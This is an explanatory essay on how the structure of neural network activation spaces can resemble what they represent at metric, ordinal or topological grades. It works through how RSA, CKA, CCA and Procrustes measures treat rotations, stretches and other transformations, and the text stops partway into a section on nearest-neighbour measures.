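# Metric, ordinal and topological grades of second-order resemblance

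## What is second-order resemblance, and what are its grades?

Two systems have second-order resemblance when the relations among the members of one match the relations among the members of the other, whether or not the members themselves share any property. On a map, for example, dots that lie close together correspond to towns that lie close together, though ink dots are nothing like towns. Philosophers and psychologists use the idea to explain how a state inside a brain or an artificial neural network could represent something outside it. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers also rely on it, often without naming it, when they report that the "geometry" of a network's internal states matches that of colours or of another network.

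Reports of second-order resemblance leave open which relations match, and there are three grades. In metric resemblance, distances match, so if two items are twice as far apart in the world as another pair, their internal states are also twice as far apart. In ordinal resemblance, only the rank order of distances matches, such as which pair is closest and which comes next. In topological resemblance, only the topology matches, meaning what connects to what and where there are holes. "The network has the structure of colour space" is a different claim at each grade and needs different evidence.

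### Activation spaces and dissimilarity matrices

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. When the network receives an input, each unit takes on a number, its activation. As Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, a layer's activations at a given moment are usually pictured as a single point in an n-dimensional space, with one axis for each of the layer's n units. This is the layer's activation space. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a region of the brain in the same way, with one axis per neuron.

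Philosophers call an internal state that represents something the vehicle, and what it represents the content. In a network, the candidate vehicles are activity patterns. If the pattern that the word "violet" evokes represents the colour violet, the pattern is the vehicle and the colour is the content. Calling a pattern a vehicle describes the role it would play if it represented something, and leaves open whether it does.

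A single point in activation space means little by itself, but several can show how items are related. In an example from Williams, a language model's patterns for "country", "town" and "city" may form one cluster, and those for "income", "payment" and "costs" another some way off. To record such relations, a researcher presents a set of items, notes the pattern that each one evokes, and measures the distance between every pair of patterns. The results form a dissimilarity matrix, which has a row and a column for each item, zeros on the diagonal, and the same values above and below it. N items therefore yield N(N − 1)/2 separate numbers, which is 6 for four items and 4,950 for a hundred. Distance can be measured in different ways, and Kriegeskorte and Kievit name the correlation distance (one minus the correlation between two patterns) as a popular option. The examples below use straight-line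 distance.

Dissimilarity matrices also make it possible to compare two networks without pairing their units. Networks often have different numbers of units, and nobody knows which unit in one corresponds to which unit in the other. Matching units is even harder between a network and a monkey's visual cortex. But their dissimilarity matrices for the same items have the same rows and columns, so one can compare them entry by entry. A matrix of distances between colours, cities or dates can be compared in the same way, even though colours and cities have no units to pair.

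### From first order to second order

The oldest explanation of how something inner could represent something outer, that the two are alike, fails for brains. A portrait shares colours and proportions with its sitter, and perhaps the idea of a tomato shares some of the tomato's redness and roundness, but nothing in the brain turns red and round when someone looks at a tomato.

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed comparing the relations among several objects with the relations among their internal representations, rather than comparing each object with its own representation. They called a match between these two sets of relations a second-order isomorphism. On their view, whatever happens inside a person who sees a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to what happens when the person sees a rectangle than to what happens when the person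 sees a green flash or tastes a persimmon. Edelman (1998), in *Representation is representation of similarities*, later built a theory of vision on this proposal. In that theory, a small number of modules, each tuned to a reference shape, respond to whatever is in view. Their responses correctly represent the similarities among shapes but need not copy the geometry of any one shape.

*How Does Mind Matter?* (O'Brien, 2015) uses "first-order resemblance" for the sharing of properties and gives a general definition of second-order resemblance as a "relation-preserving mapping" between two systems. One system is a set V of vehicles and the other a set O of objects, each with its own relations. They resemble each other at second order if at least some vehicles can be paired one-to-one with objects, and at least some relations among vehicles one-to-one with relations among objects, so that whenever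 a relation holds among vehicles, its partner holds among the corresponding objects. In symbols, if R(v₁, v₂), then R*(f(v₁), f(v₂)), where f pairs vehicles with objects and R* is the partner of R.

O'Brien's example, which he borrows from the philosopher Fred Dretske, is a thermostat. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools, eventually closing the circuit that lights the furnace. The strip's curvatures are the vehicles and the air temperatures are the objects, and the ordering of curvatures mirrors the ordering of temperatures. O'Brien argues that this correspondence, rather than the causal link between air and strip alone, explains why the device works. A strip that warmed and cooled with the room but kept its shape would still be causally linked to the air, but it would never turn on the furnace.

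The paired relations can be of different kinds, unlike those on a map, where distance corresponds to distance. Williams discusses place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Cells for adjacent places tend to have strong excitatory connections with each other, so strength of connection in the brain corresponds to adjacency in the world.

The definition is easy to satisfy, as its defenders admit. O'Brien says the strip's curvatures mirror the temperature of the room and also any other collection of things, anywhere, with the same relational organisation. Williams points out that on a theory of representation with no further requirement, almost any structure would represent almost anything. Both philosophers add a condition about use, roughly that the system must exploit the correspondence to succeed at something. But how easy it is to find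 a correspondence also depends on what it has to preserve. Any two sets of four things can be paired one-to-one, so a match that preserves only distinctness is guaranteed, while one that preserves the ratios of all distances is not.

### What "degree of resemblance" can mean

Someone who says a network resembles colour space "to a high degree" may be talking about the kind of relation the mapping preserves, how much of each system it covers, or how small its errors are. A resemblance can be high in one of these respects and low in another.

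Second-order resemblance is metric, ordinal or topological depending on the kind of relation that R stands for in O'Brien's definition. At the metric grade, R has the form "the distance between v₁ and v₂ is k times the distance between v₃ and v₄". At the ordinal grade, it is "v₁ and v₂ are closer together than v₃ and v₄". At the topological grade, R relates a point to a set. The mathematical survey *Topology and Data* explains that topology discards the numerical values of distances and keeps only the "infinite nearness of a point to a subset". For example, the number 1, unlike the number 2, is infinitely near the set of all numbers below 1, because some numbers in that set are closer to 1 than any given positive distance.

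The terms homomorphism and isomorphism describe a mapping's coverage, but authors define them differently. A mapping that covers only some vehicles and preserves only some relations satisfies O'Brien's basic definition of second-order resemblance. He calls the mapping a homomorphism when it includes every vehicle and preserves every relation defined on the vehicles, and an isomorphism when it is also one-to-one and leaves no object without a vehicle. In *Representations and Models in Psychology*, Suppes, Pavel and Falmagne (1994) define an isomorphism as a one-to-one function f from the whole of one set onto the whole of the other, such that x stands in relation R to y exactly when f(x) stands in relation R′ to f(y). A homomorphism meets the same conditions, except that f need not be one-to-one. They drop that condition because in measurement distinct things often receive the same number,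 as two stones of equal weight do.

The usage of Suppes and colleagues is more convenient for comparing spaces because it specifies when items may be merged. A homomorphism in their sense may send two items to one point only if the relation does not distinguish them. At the metric grade, this means the items must be at distance zero from each other. A network that gives two visibly different blues the same activity pattern is therefore not metrically homomorphic to colour space, however well it places every other colour. It has only a partial resemblance, which holds over the other colours.

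Resemblance is usually partial. Activation space contains countless points that no input ever evokes, and an experiment samples a few dozen or a few thousand of the points that inputs do evoke. O'Brien expects the correspondences relevant to representation to be generally weaker than isomorphism.

Measured distances never match perfectly, so researchers summarise how well two representations agree with a score. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two dissimilarity matrices, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two centred matrices of pairwise similarities. A high score does not guarantee a high grade of resemblance. If every distance matched exactly, the topology would have to match too, but a nearly perfect score can occur even when the topology differs. Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, give an example. They sampled 1,000 points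 from the surface of a torus, a hollow doughnut, and flattened the torus into a ring. The rank correlation between the two dissimilarity matrices was 0.986, although a torus has two independent loops, one around the central hole and one around the tube, and the ring has only the first. Flattening pressed the upper and lower surfaces together, which, with 1,000 points, barely changed the ranks of the distances.

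### Transformations and what they preserve

Mathematicians define a kind of structure by the transformations that leave it unchanged, and neural network researchers now do the same. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the activity of a layer as a matrix **R** with one row per item and one column per unit. They call two such matrices equivalent under a group of transformations if some member of the group turns one into the other. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation never changes the score. Each class of transformations below contains the one above it. In the formulas, **Q** is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), *a* is a positive number, **A** is any invertible matrix, and **b** is a fixed vector added to every row.

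| Class | Form | What every member preserves | What a member may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isometries | **RQ** + **b** | All distances | Where the points lie and how they are turned |
| Similarities | a**RQ** + **b** | Ratios of distances, rank order of distances, angles between the lines that join items | The size of the whole |
| Invertible affine maps | **RA** + **b** | Straight lines, parallels, midpoints | Angles, ratios of distances in different directions, rank order of distances |
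| Homeomorphisms | Any continuous map with a continuous inverse | Connectedness, holes, number of dimensions | Straightness and every fact about distance |
| One-to-one maps | Any pairing of points | Which items are distinct | Everything else |

Even the narrowest class, the isometries, can change which unit carries what, because swapping two units of a layer is a special case of reflection. In most networks the numbering of units is arbitrary, so nothing is lost. Klabunde and colleagues mention an exception: some word embeddings are built to have axes that people can interpret, each running between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", and a rotation would destroy this feature. Shifts preserve the distances between patterns but change the angle that two patterns form at the origin of the space, so a measure built on those angles can react to a shift.

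The metric grade corresponds to the similarities, so two arrangements match at that grade if a rotation, reflection, shift and single change of scale carry one onto the other. The topological grade corresponds to the homeomorphisms. The ordinal grade has no row in the table, and it does not correspond to the affine maps, because they can change the order of distances. For example, if three items lie in a plane at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first is at distance 1 from the second and distance 2 from the third. Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of three, which is an invertible affine map, changes the distance of 1 to 3 and leaves the distance of 2 unchanged, so the third item is now closer to the first than the second is. A finite set of items can also keep all its distance ranks under a change that is not affine, as the example in the next section does. Defining the ordinal grade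 requires transforming the distances instead of the points. Two dissimilarity matrices match ordinally if some increasing function turns the entries of one into the entries of the other.

### Four items on a line

Suppose that four events A, B, C and D took place in years 0, 1, 3 and 7, and that a layer of two units responds to them with the patterns (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (1.8, 2.4) and (4.2, 5.6). Neither unit's activation equals the year, but the patterns lie on a straight line, at distances of 1, 3 and 7 from the first, so the distance between any two patterns equals the number of years between their events. The table gives the six pairwise distances for this arrangement and for three others that a different layer might have produced, each described by positions along a line.

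| Pair | 0, 1, 3, 7 | 0, 2, 6, 14 | 0, 2, 5, 11 | 0, 6, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B–C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| A–C | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| C–D | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| B–D | 6 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| A–D | 7 | 14 | 11 | 10 |

Positions 0, 2, 6, 14 double every distance. This is a similarity, and the resemblance to the original is metric.

With positions 0, 2, 5, 11 the ratios are gone. The gap between B and C was twice the gap between A and B, and now it is one and a half times as large. But the distances still increase from the top of the column to the bottom, so the rank order is intact and the resemblance is ordinal. (An affine map could not have produced this case. On a line, an invertible affine map only multiplies by a constant and shifts, which makes it a similarity.)

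Positions 0, 6, 9, 10 keep the events in date order but change how the distances rank. C–D moves from fourth shortest to shortest, and A–B from shortest to fourth shortest. A continuous curve that always rises can take 0 to 0, 1 to 6, 3 to 9 and 7 to 10, stretching the early years and compressing the late ones. A homeomorphism of the line therefore carries the old positions to the new ones.

The order of items along a dimension is easy to confuse with the rank order of the distances between them. The first compares individual items (B came after A), while the second compares pairs (A and B are closer together than C and D). A researcher who finds that a network arranges events along a direction in the correct temporal sequence has established the order of the items, but the column for 0, 6, 9, 10 shows how little this implies about the rank order of distances. For points on a line, the distance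 ranks do fix the sequence, except for which end comes first, because the middle item of any three is the one not involved in the longest of their three distances. Suppes and colleagues describe a similar gap in the measurement of sensation. Ranking stimuli by intensity yields only an order, whereas ranking the differences between stimuli can, under sufficiently strong assumptions, yield a numerical scale that is fixed except for its unit and zero point. With enough items, the ranks of distances can come close to fixing the distances themselves.

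Neighbourhood structure, meaning which items are nearest to which, is part of ordinal structure because it depends only on distance ranks. In the original arrangement, B's nearest neighbour is A and C's is B. With A, B, C and D at positions 0, 6, 9 and 10, B's nearest neighbour is C and C's is D. The sequence is the same in both arrangements, but a classifier that gives each event the label of its nearest neighbour would treat them differently.

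The example also shows that the grade of resemblance differs from the correlation score. The column for 0, 2, 5, 11 does not preserve the ratios of the distances in the first column, yet the linear correlation between the two columns is 0.997, close enough to 1 to make an unwary reader think it does. For 0, 6, 9, 10 the correlation is about 0.26, whether computed on the distances or their ranks, even though the sequence is perfectly preserved.

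The positions 0, 6, 9, 10 are a topological match in the sense that a homeomorphism of the whole line produces them. Four points taken alone have no topology worth preserving, because no point is infinitely near another, so every one-to-one map between two sets of four points is trivially continuous. Exchanging B and C, for example, gives positions 0, 9, 6, 10. The exchange is also a homeomorphism between four-point sets, but no continuous one-to-one map of the line would produce those positions.

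A finite sample has an informative shape only once someone supplies a scale or a graph. Brown and Farivar describe the usual procedure, which is to pick a linkage radius and join every two points that are no farther apart than that radius. A radius of 3 connects A, B and C and leaves out D, both in the original arrangement and in 0, 2, 5, 11. In 0, 6, 9, 10, the same radius connects B, C and D and leaves out A. In 0, 2, 6, 14, which has exactly the shape of the original, it connects only A and B, because the distances have doubled and the radius has not. No single radius is the right one, so the procedure sweeps through all of them and records which groups, loops and voids persist over a long range of radii.

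The order in which links appear during such a sweep depends only on the ranks of the distances, while their sizes determine the radii at which the links appear. The topological features computed from a finite sample therefore partly reflect ordinal information, and a homeomorphism that scrambles the ranks can change them. Dense sampling reduces this problem because, as Brown and Farivar note, the computed features converge on those of the underlying space as the number of points grows. Four points are far too few, and whether a few dozen stimuli are enough depends on the shape of the space.

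### The parallel with scales of measurement

Psychology has a familiar classification built on the same principle. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for seven years, without agreeing, over whether human sensation can be measured. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which transformations of the numbers preserve the scale's information. A nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, allows any one-to-one substitution. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any increasing function. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, allows x′ = ax + b, and a ratio scale, such as length, allows only x′ = ax. Each group of transformations contains the next, so the scale that allows the fewest transformations carries the most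 information.

Ratio scales correspond to the metric grade and ordinal scales to the ordinal grade, provided that the numbers are the entries of a dissimilarity matrix. Stevens's example of time shows why this condition matters. Dates form an interval scale, since year zero is a convention, while periods between dates form a ratio scale, since one period can be twice as long as another. Positions are like dates, and distances are like periods. Applying an arbitrary increasing function to the distances gives an ordinal resemblance like that of 0, 2, 5, 11, while applying one to the positions gives a result like 0, 6, 9, 10. Nominal scales correspond to bare one-to-one maps. Stevens's list has no counterpart for topology in more than one dimension, because his scales assign single numbers, and points on a line cannot form a loop.

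Stevens also concluded from his classification that a statistic is appropriate to a scale if the permitted transformations leave it unchanged. The median case in a set of data remains the median under any increasing function, but the case at the mean does not generally remain at the mean. Klabunde and colleagues similarly require a similarity measure to be invariant to exactly those transformations under which the representations count as equivalent. Researchers now regard the rank correlation as the ordinal statistic, but Stevens observed that it treats the steps between successive ranks as equal. Its value is 1 whenever two rank orders agree, whatever the sizes of the distances. A value such as 0.6, however, depends on treating the step from rank 1 to rank 2 as equal to the step from rank 5 to rank 6, which cannot be established from ordinal data.

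The rule has had a mixed reception. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson objected especially to its use in statistical software to guide which analyses a user may run, and Stevens conceded that "illegal" statistics on ordinal data often lead to fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson's objection concerns how far scale types should govern the choice of analysis. It does not affect the definition of structure by transformations, which is all that the grades rely on.

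Treating a variable as measurable on a certain type of scale makes an empirical assumption about that variable (Narens, 1981). Similarly, anyone who counts two activation spaces as the same because their distance ranks agree assumes that the sizes of the distances make no difference to whatever the comparison is supposed to explain. This assumption can be tested in a trained network by changing the sizes while keeping the ranks, then checking whether the later layers still produce the same output.

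## Which transformations do RSA, CKA and related measures ignore?

Every similarity measure counts some differences between two activation spaces and ignores others, so choosing a measure means making assumptions of this kind before looking at any data. Rotating a layer's activations leaves most of the scores described below unchanged, while stretching them along one axis changes only some of the scores.

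Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most measures into two families. Measures in the first family fit a mapping from one network's units to the other's and score how good the fit is. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and Procrustes distance work this way. Measures in the second family, which includes RSA and CKA, compare two tables of relations among items without fitting a mapping.

### The two choices in RSA

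In RSA, a researcher chooses a measure of dissimilarity between patterns, uses it to build a dissimilarity matrix for each system, and compares the two matrices with a second measure, the comparator. The dissimilarity measure determines which changes to the activation space leave the matrix unchanged, and Klabunde and colleagues point out that the score is then unchanged too. The comparator determines which changes to the matrix leave the score unchanged, and therefore whether the score depends on the sizes of the dissimilarities or only on their ranks.

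*Representational models* shows that several common dissimilarities can be computed from a single table of dot products. If Gᵢⱼ is the dot product of patterns i and j, the squared Euclidean (straight-line) distance between them is Gᵢᵢ − 2Gᵢⱼ + Gⱼⱼ, up to a constant factor, and the cosine distance is 1 − Gᵢⱼ/√(GᵢᵢGⱼⱼ). Rotations and reflections preserve both distances because they preserve dot products. Shifting all patterns by the same vector preserves Euclidean distances but not cosine distances, which depend on angles at the origin. Cosine distance also ignores the length of each pattern, so multiplying only one pattern by ten does not change any of the cosine distances.

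The correlation distance is the cosine distance after subtracting each pattern's mean across units. This subtraction removes the pattern's component along the direction in which all units are equally active. A rotation can move patterns towards or away from that direction, so RSA is sensitive to rotation when it uses the correlation distance, but not when it uses the cosine or Euclidean distance. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) therefore overgeneralise when they describe RSA as sensitive to rotation in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

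The choice of distance measure can erase the structure under study. In the example of the four events, the layer responded to B, C and D with the patterns (0.6, 0.8), (1.8, 2.4) and (4.2, 5.6). All three point in the same direction from the origin, so the cosine and correlation distances between them are zero. Event A, at (0, 0), has no direction, so its cosine and correlation distances are undefined. Euclidean distances reproduce the intervals between the events exactly, but the popular correlation distance does not show that the layer encodes dates.

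Brain recordings are noisy, often more so in some directions of the activation space than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it as the Euclidean distance after a linear recoding that whitens the noise, making it equally large in every direction. Its square is (**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ)**Σ**⁻¹(**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ)ᵀ, where **Σ** is the covariance of the noise. Stretching an axis stretches signal and noise together, and the recoding undoes both. The distance is therefore invariant to every invertible affine map, provided that **Σ** is estimated in the transformed space. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a matrix of these distances captures the information available in any linear projection of the patterns. Most artificial networks, however, give identical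 activations whenever they receive the same input, so they have no noise from which to estimate **Σ**.

*Comparing RDMs*, a documentation page for the RSA software package rsatoolbox, orders the comparators from strict to lenient. Let **r**₁ and **r**₂ be the lists of off-diagonal entries of the two matrices.

- The cosine similarity, **r**₁·**r**₂/(‖**r**₁‖‖**r**₂‖), allows one list to be a multiple of the other.
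- The Pearson correlation is the same formula after subtracting each list's mean. It also allows an added constant.
- Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations allow any increasing function.

The steps of the ladder correspond to Stevens's ratio, interval and ordinal scales, applied to distances. A score of 1 guarantees a metric match only with the cosine comparator. A Pearson correlation can be 1 even when a constant has been added to every distance, which changes their ratios. Ignoring such a constant can be useful, because equal amounts of independent noise in every pattern raise all the squared distances by about the same amount.

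Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed the Spearman correlation between the entries above the diagonal when they introduced RSA in 2008, according to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021). The reason, according to Nili, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, is that a computational model predicts neural activity, but a scanner records something that may be nonlinearly related to it, such as changes in blood oxygen. Unless the model also covers the measurement, it is safer to assume that it predicts only the rank order of the dissimilarities. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* uses Spearman's coefficient on similar grounds, because brain responses and people's similarity judgments were expected to rise together but not proportionally.

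This argument is about measuring instruments, so it does not apply when both systems are artificial networks whose activations can be read exactly. A researcher who still prefers ranks in that case needs another reason to ignore the sizes of the distances.

Ties also complicate rank correlations. A model which predicts that all animals are equally unlike all tools assigns the same value to many pairs, and most rank correlations give such coarse models higher scores than more detailed ones. Nili and colleagues therefore recommend Kendall's τ_A, which is more likely to score the true model above a simplified one with ties. The current recommendation in rsatoolbox is the average Spearman correlation under random tie-breaking, which has the same advantage and is faster to compute.

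The choice of comparator sometimes makes little difference in practice. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports that Pearson and Spearman RSA produced nearly identical brain maps in a study of scene perception, correlated at 0.99. But they don't always agree. Squaring every distance leaves all Spearman scores unchanged, yet it raises the Pearson correlation between the arrangements 0, 1, 3, 7 and 0, 6, 9, 10 from 0.26 to 0.42. A report of "Pearson RSA" is therefore incomplete unless it states whether the distances were squared.

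### Deriving linear CKA

CKA starts from similarities instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it to the study of neural networks. Let **X** and **Y** be the activity matrices of two layers for the same n items, with the mean of each column subtracted so that each cloud of patterns is centred on the origin. The n × n matrix **XX**ᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of patterns in the first layer, and **YY**ᵀ does the same for the second. Multiplying the corresponding entries of these two matrices and adding up the products gives

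tr(**XX**ᵀ**YY**ᵀ) = ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The left-hand side compares the layers item pair by item pair. On the right, each entry of **Y**ᵀ**X** is, up to a constant factor, the covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other. Comparing pairs of items thus gives the same total as comparing pairs of units.

The total grows with the size of the activations. Dividing by the corresponding quantities for each layer on its own removes this dependence and yields linear CKA:

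CKA = ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖² / (‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖).

Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1. Replacing **X** by a**XQ**, where **Q** is a rotation or reflection, changes **XX**ᵀ to a²**XQQ**ᵀ**X**ᵀ. This equals a²**XX**ᵀ because **QQ**ᵀ is the identity matrix, and the a² cancels in the division. Subtracting the column means removes shifts, so linear CKA is invariant to all similarities. It is not invariant to general linear maps, because replacing **X** by **XA** gives **XAA**ᵀ**X**ᵀ, and the **AA**ᵀ does not cancel.

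The three items in the previous section were at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). Stretching the horizontal axis by a factor of three gives a linear CKA of 0.75 between the old and new arrangements. Duplicating a unit has the same effect as stretching its axis by √2, because both copies contribute to every dot product. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that scaling or duplicating features reweights their contributions, so two networks can contain the same features and still have a linear CKA below 1.

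Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite the formula in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the patterns vary most, second most, and so on. Let **u**ᵢ be the unit-length list of the items' positions along the i-th component of the first layer, and λᵢ the (unnormalised) variance along it. Let **v**ⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the second layer. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(**u**ᵢ·**v**ⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

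CKA weights agreement between two components in proportion to the variance of both, so a few large components can determine nearly the whole score. In the study of scene perception, switching from Pearson RSA to CKA raised the apparent alignment of a higher visual region and lowered that of early visual areas, although the two sets of results still correlated at 0.91. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* attributes these changes to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components.

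### Radial kernels and their bandwidth

A kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to each pair of patterns. Linear CKA uses the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues also tested the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(**x**, **y**) = exp(−‖**x** − **y**‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical patterns and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls, and so how much small distances count relative to large ones. To compute CKA, one builds a matrix of these similarities for each layer, centres both matrices so that every row and column sums to zero, and takes the cosine between them.

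RBF similarities depend only on distances, so RBF CKA is invariant to isometries. With a fixed σ it would not be invariant to scale, because doubling every distance would bring more similarities close to zero. Kornblith and colleagues make it invariant to scale by setting σ to a fraction of the median distance in each layer.

For the four events, RBF CKA between 0, 1, 3, 7 and 0, 6, 9, 10 is 0.91 when the bandwidth σ is a fifth of the median distance, 0.73 at two fifths and 0.62 at four fifths. With an extremely narrow bandwidth, every item is similar only to itself, so any two arrangements of distinct items look alike and the score approaches 1. With an extremely wide bandwidth, the similarity is approximately 1 − ‖**x** − **y**‖²/2σ², and the score approaches that of linear CKA, 0.67. So a higher RBF score at a narrow bandwidth does not necessarily mean that local structure matches better.

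### RSA and CKA as one method

RSA and CKA come from different research communities and usually give different numbers. The neuroscientist Alex Williams (not the philosopher quoted earlier) showed in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (2024) that the two become largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives the full statement. It defines dissimilarities from any kernel matrix **K** by Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, which for dot products is the squared Euclidean distance, and centres **D** so that its rows and columns sum to zero. The cosine between two dissimilarity matrices centred this way equals the cosine between the two centred kernel matrices, which is CKA.

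Kᵢᵢ is constant along each row of **D** and Kⱼⱼ is constant down each column, so centring removes both and leaves −2 times the centred kernel matrix. The factor −2 appears in both systems, so it cancels in the cosine. For the RBF kernel, the corresponding dissimilarity is 2 − 2k, which rises with distance and then levels off. Alex Williams notes that this makes RBF CKA closely related to topological RSA, a recent method that also flattens large distances.

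This centring removes an average for each row and column, whereas a Pearson correlation removes one overall average. Suppose one system places three items at 1, −1 and 0 on a line and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances are 4, 1, 1 for the first and 0, 9, 9 for the second. Their uncentred cosine is 1/3, their Pearson correlation is −1, and linear CKA between the systems is 0. According to Alex Williams, the uncentred cosine cannot fall below 1/3 for any arrangements of three points in a plane. He counts this as a reason for centring, but leaves open whether centring is desirable in general.

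The same formula can also be derived statistically. The entries of a dissimilarity matrix are not independent, because all the distances that involve a given item depend on the same measurements of that item. rsatoolbox offers a "whitened" cosine that corrects for these dependencies, and under a simplified model of them it is exactly equivalent to linear CKA. Neither equivalence covers rank correlations, however. RSA with Spearman's coefficient tests for an ordinal match, and no choice of kernel makes CKA do the same.

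### Measures that fit a mapping

CCA looks for the direction in each activation space along which the items' positions correlate most strongly between the two systems. The correlation it finds is ρ₁. It then repeats the search among directions whose positions are uncorrelated with those already found, which gives ρ₂ and so on, up to p, the number of units in the narrower layer. A common summary is the mean squared correlation, which Kornblith and colleagues express in the same terms as CKA:

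R²_CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²)/p = Σᵢⱼ (**u**ᵢ·**v**ⱼ)²/p.

This is CKA's numerator without the weights λᵢ and μⱼ, so a component with a thousandth of the variance counts as much as one with half. Because CCA ignores how much variance lies along each direction, it is invariant to every invertible affine map. The CCA score between the three items before and after their threefold stretch is therefore 1.

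Two variants of CCA restore some of the weighting by variance. SVCCA first drops the components with the least variance, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to the canonical directions that account for more of one layer's activity. Neither is fully invariant to linear maps. A strong enough stretch can change which components SVCCA keeps. The weights in projection-weighted CCA depend on the individual units, so even a rotation can change its score.

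Procrustes distance allows less freedom than CCA. After centring both matrices and scaling each so that its squared entries sum to 1, one finds the rotation or reflection that brings the first as close as possible to the second:

d² = min ‖**XQ** − **Y**‖² = 2 − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …),

where the sᵢ are the singular values of **X**ᵀ**Y**, which measure how much the two layers vary together along matched directions. The numerator of linear CKA is s₁² + s₂² + …, the sum of the squares of the same numbers. Squaring favours the strongest shared directions, so Procrustes distance is more sensitive to the weaker ones.

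A fitted rotation can itself be informative. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, checked whether the best rotation between a language model and a further-trained version of it was close to a reordering of units. If it is, individual units in the two models match nearly one to one, which a rotation-invariant measure could not detect.

### The case against invariance to every linear map

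The argument for CCA's broad invariance is that later layers can undo any invertible linear transformation of the activations. A layer usually passes its activations **X** to the next one through a weight matrix **W**. Replacing **X** by **XA** and **W** by **A**⁻¹**W** leaves the product **XW** unchanged, along with everything the network computes from it. It seems natural that a similarity score should not change either. Kornblith and colleagues accept that this is intuitive but reject the conclusion for three reasons.

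Suppose a layer has at least as many units as there are items, and its n patterns are linearly independent. Then every measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps gives all such layers the same score against any third representation, whether the layers are trained or random. To prove this, take two such layers **X** and **Y** of the same width. The n patterns of each can be extended to a basis of its activation space, and some invertible **A** maps the first basis to the second, so **XA** = **Y**. If s is the measure and **Z** is the third representation, then s(**X**, **Z**) = s(**XA**, **Z**) = s(**Y**, **Z**).

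With three items, CCA ignores shape even in a layer of two units, because centring removes one dimension. The items form a triangle, and an invertible affine map can turn any triangle into any other, so CCA gives every pair of triangles a score of 1.

Presenting more items than units would solve this problem for many layers. But Kornblith and colleagues observe that some convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small filters across an image) have layers with more units than the training set has examples, and it would be odd if comparing two networks took more examples than training them. CKA also has a problem with wide layers. Murphy and colleagues show that its standard form approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when units far outnumber items, so it needs a null baseline. A debiased version of CKA removes this effect, but the theorem rules out such a correction for a fully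 invariant measure.

The second ground is that stretching the inputs changes how gradient descent, the procedure that trains most networks, learns from them, while rotating them does not. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the input directions with the largest variance, so when training stops early, the solution depends on the scale of the inputs. Two layers related by a stretch may be interchangeable for a next layer whose weights have been adjusted to match, but they are different starting points for further training.

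Third, they argue that the scale of directions carries information. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, so the distances between items, which depend mostly on those components, are similar too. Engineers also use such distances, for instance to transfer the style of one picture to another. An invariant measure gives the same score whether two networks are similar only in their large components or only in their small ones.

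Mutual information, which measures how much one layer's activity reveals about another's, is invariant to every invertible map, including nonlinear ones. In a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so the measure cannot distinguish one pair of layers from another.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one in the same position. With linear CKA, it was in 99.3 per cent of cases. RBF CKA was about as accurate at bandwidths of 0.4 and 0.8 times the median distance, but its accuracy was only 80.6 per cent at 0.2. Accuracy was 45.4 per cent for linear regression from one layer to the other, 15.1 per cent for the better version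 of SVCCA, 11.1 per cent for projection-weighted CCA and 10.6 per cent for mean squared CCA.

These results do not settle the general question. On transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, every measure did better than chance, and mean squared CCA was among the best. The test also assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar. This is reasonable for telling layers apart, but it does not show that stretching an activation space changes what its states represent.

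### Shared neighbours and spanning trees

Some measures record only which items stand in a certain relation. Mutual k-nearest neighbours finds, for each item, its k closest neighbours in each system and counts how many the two sets share:

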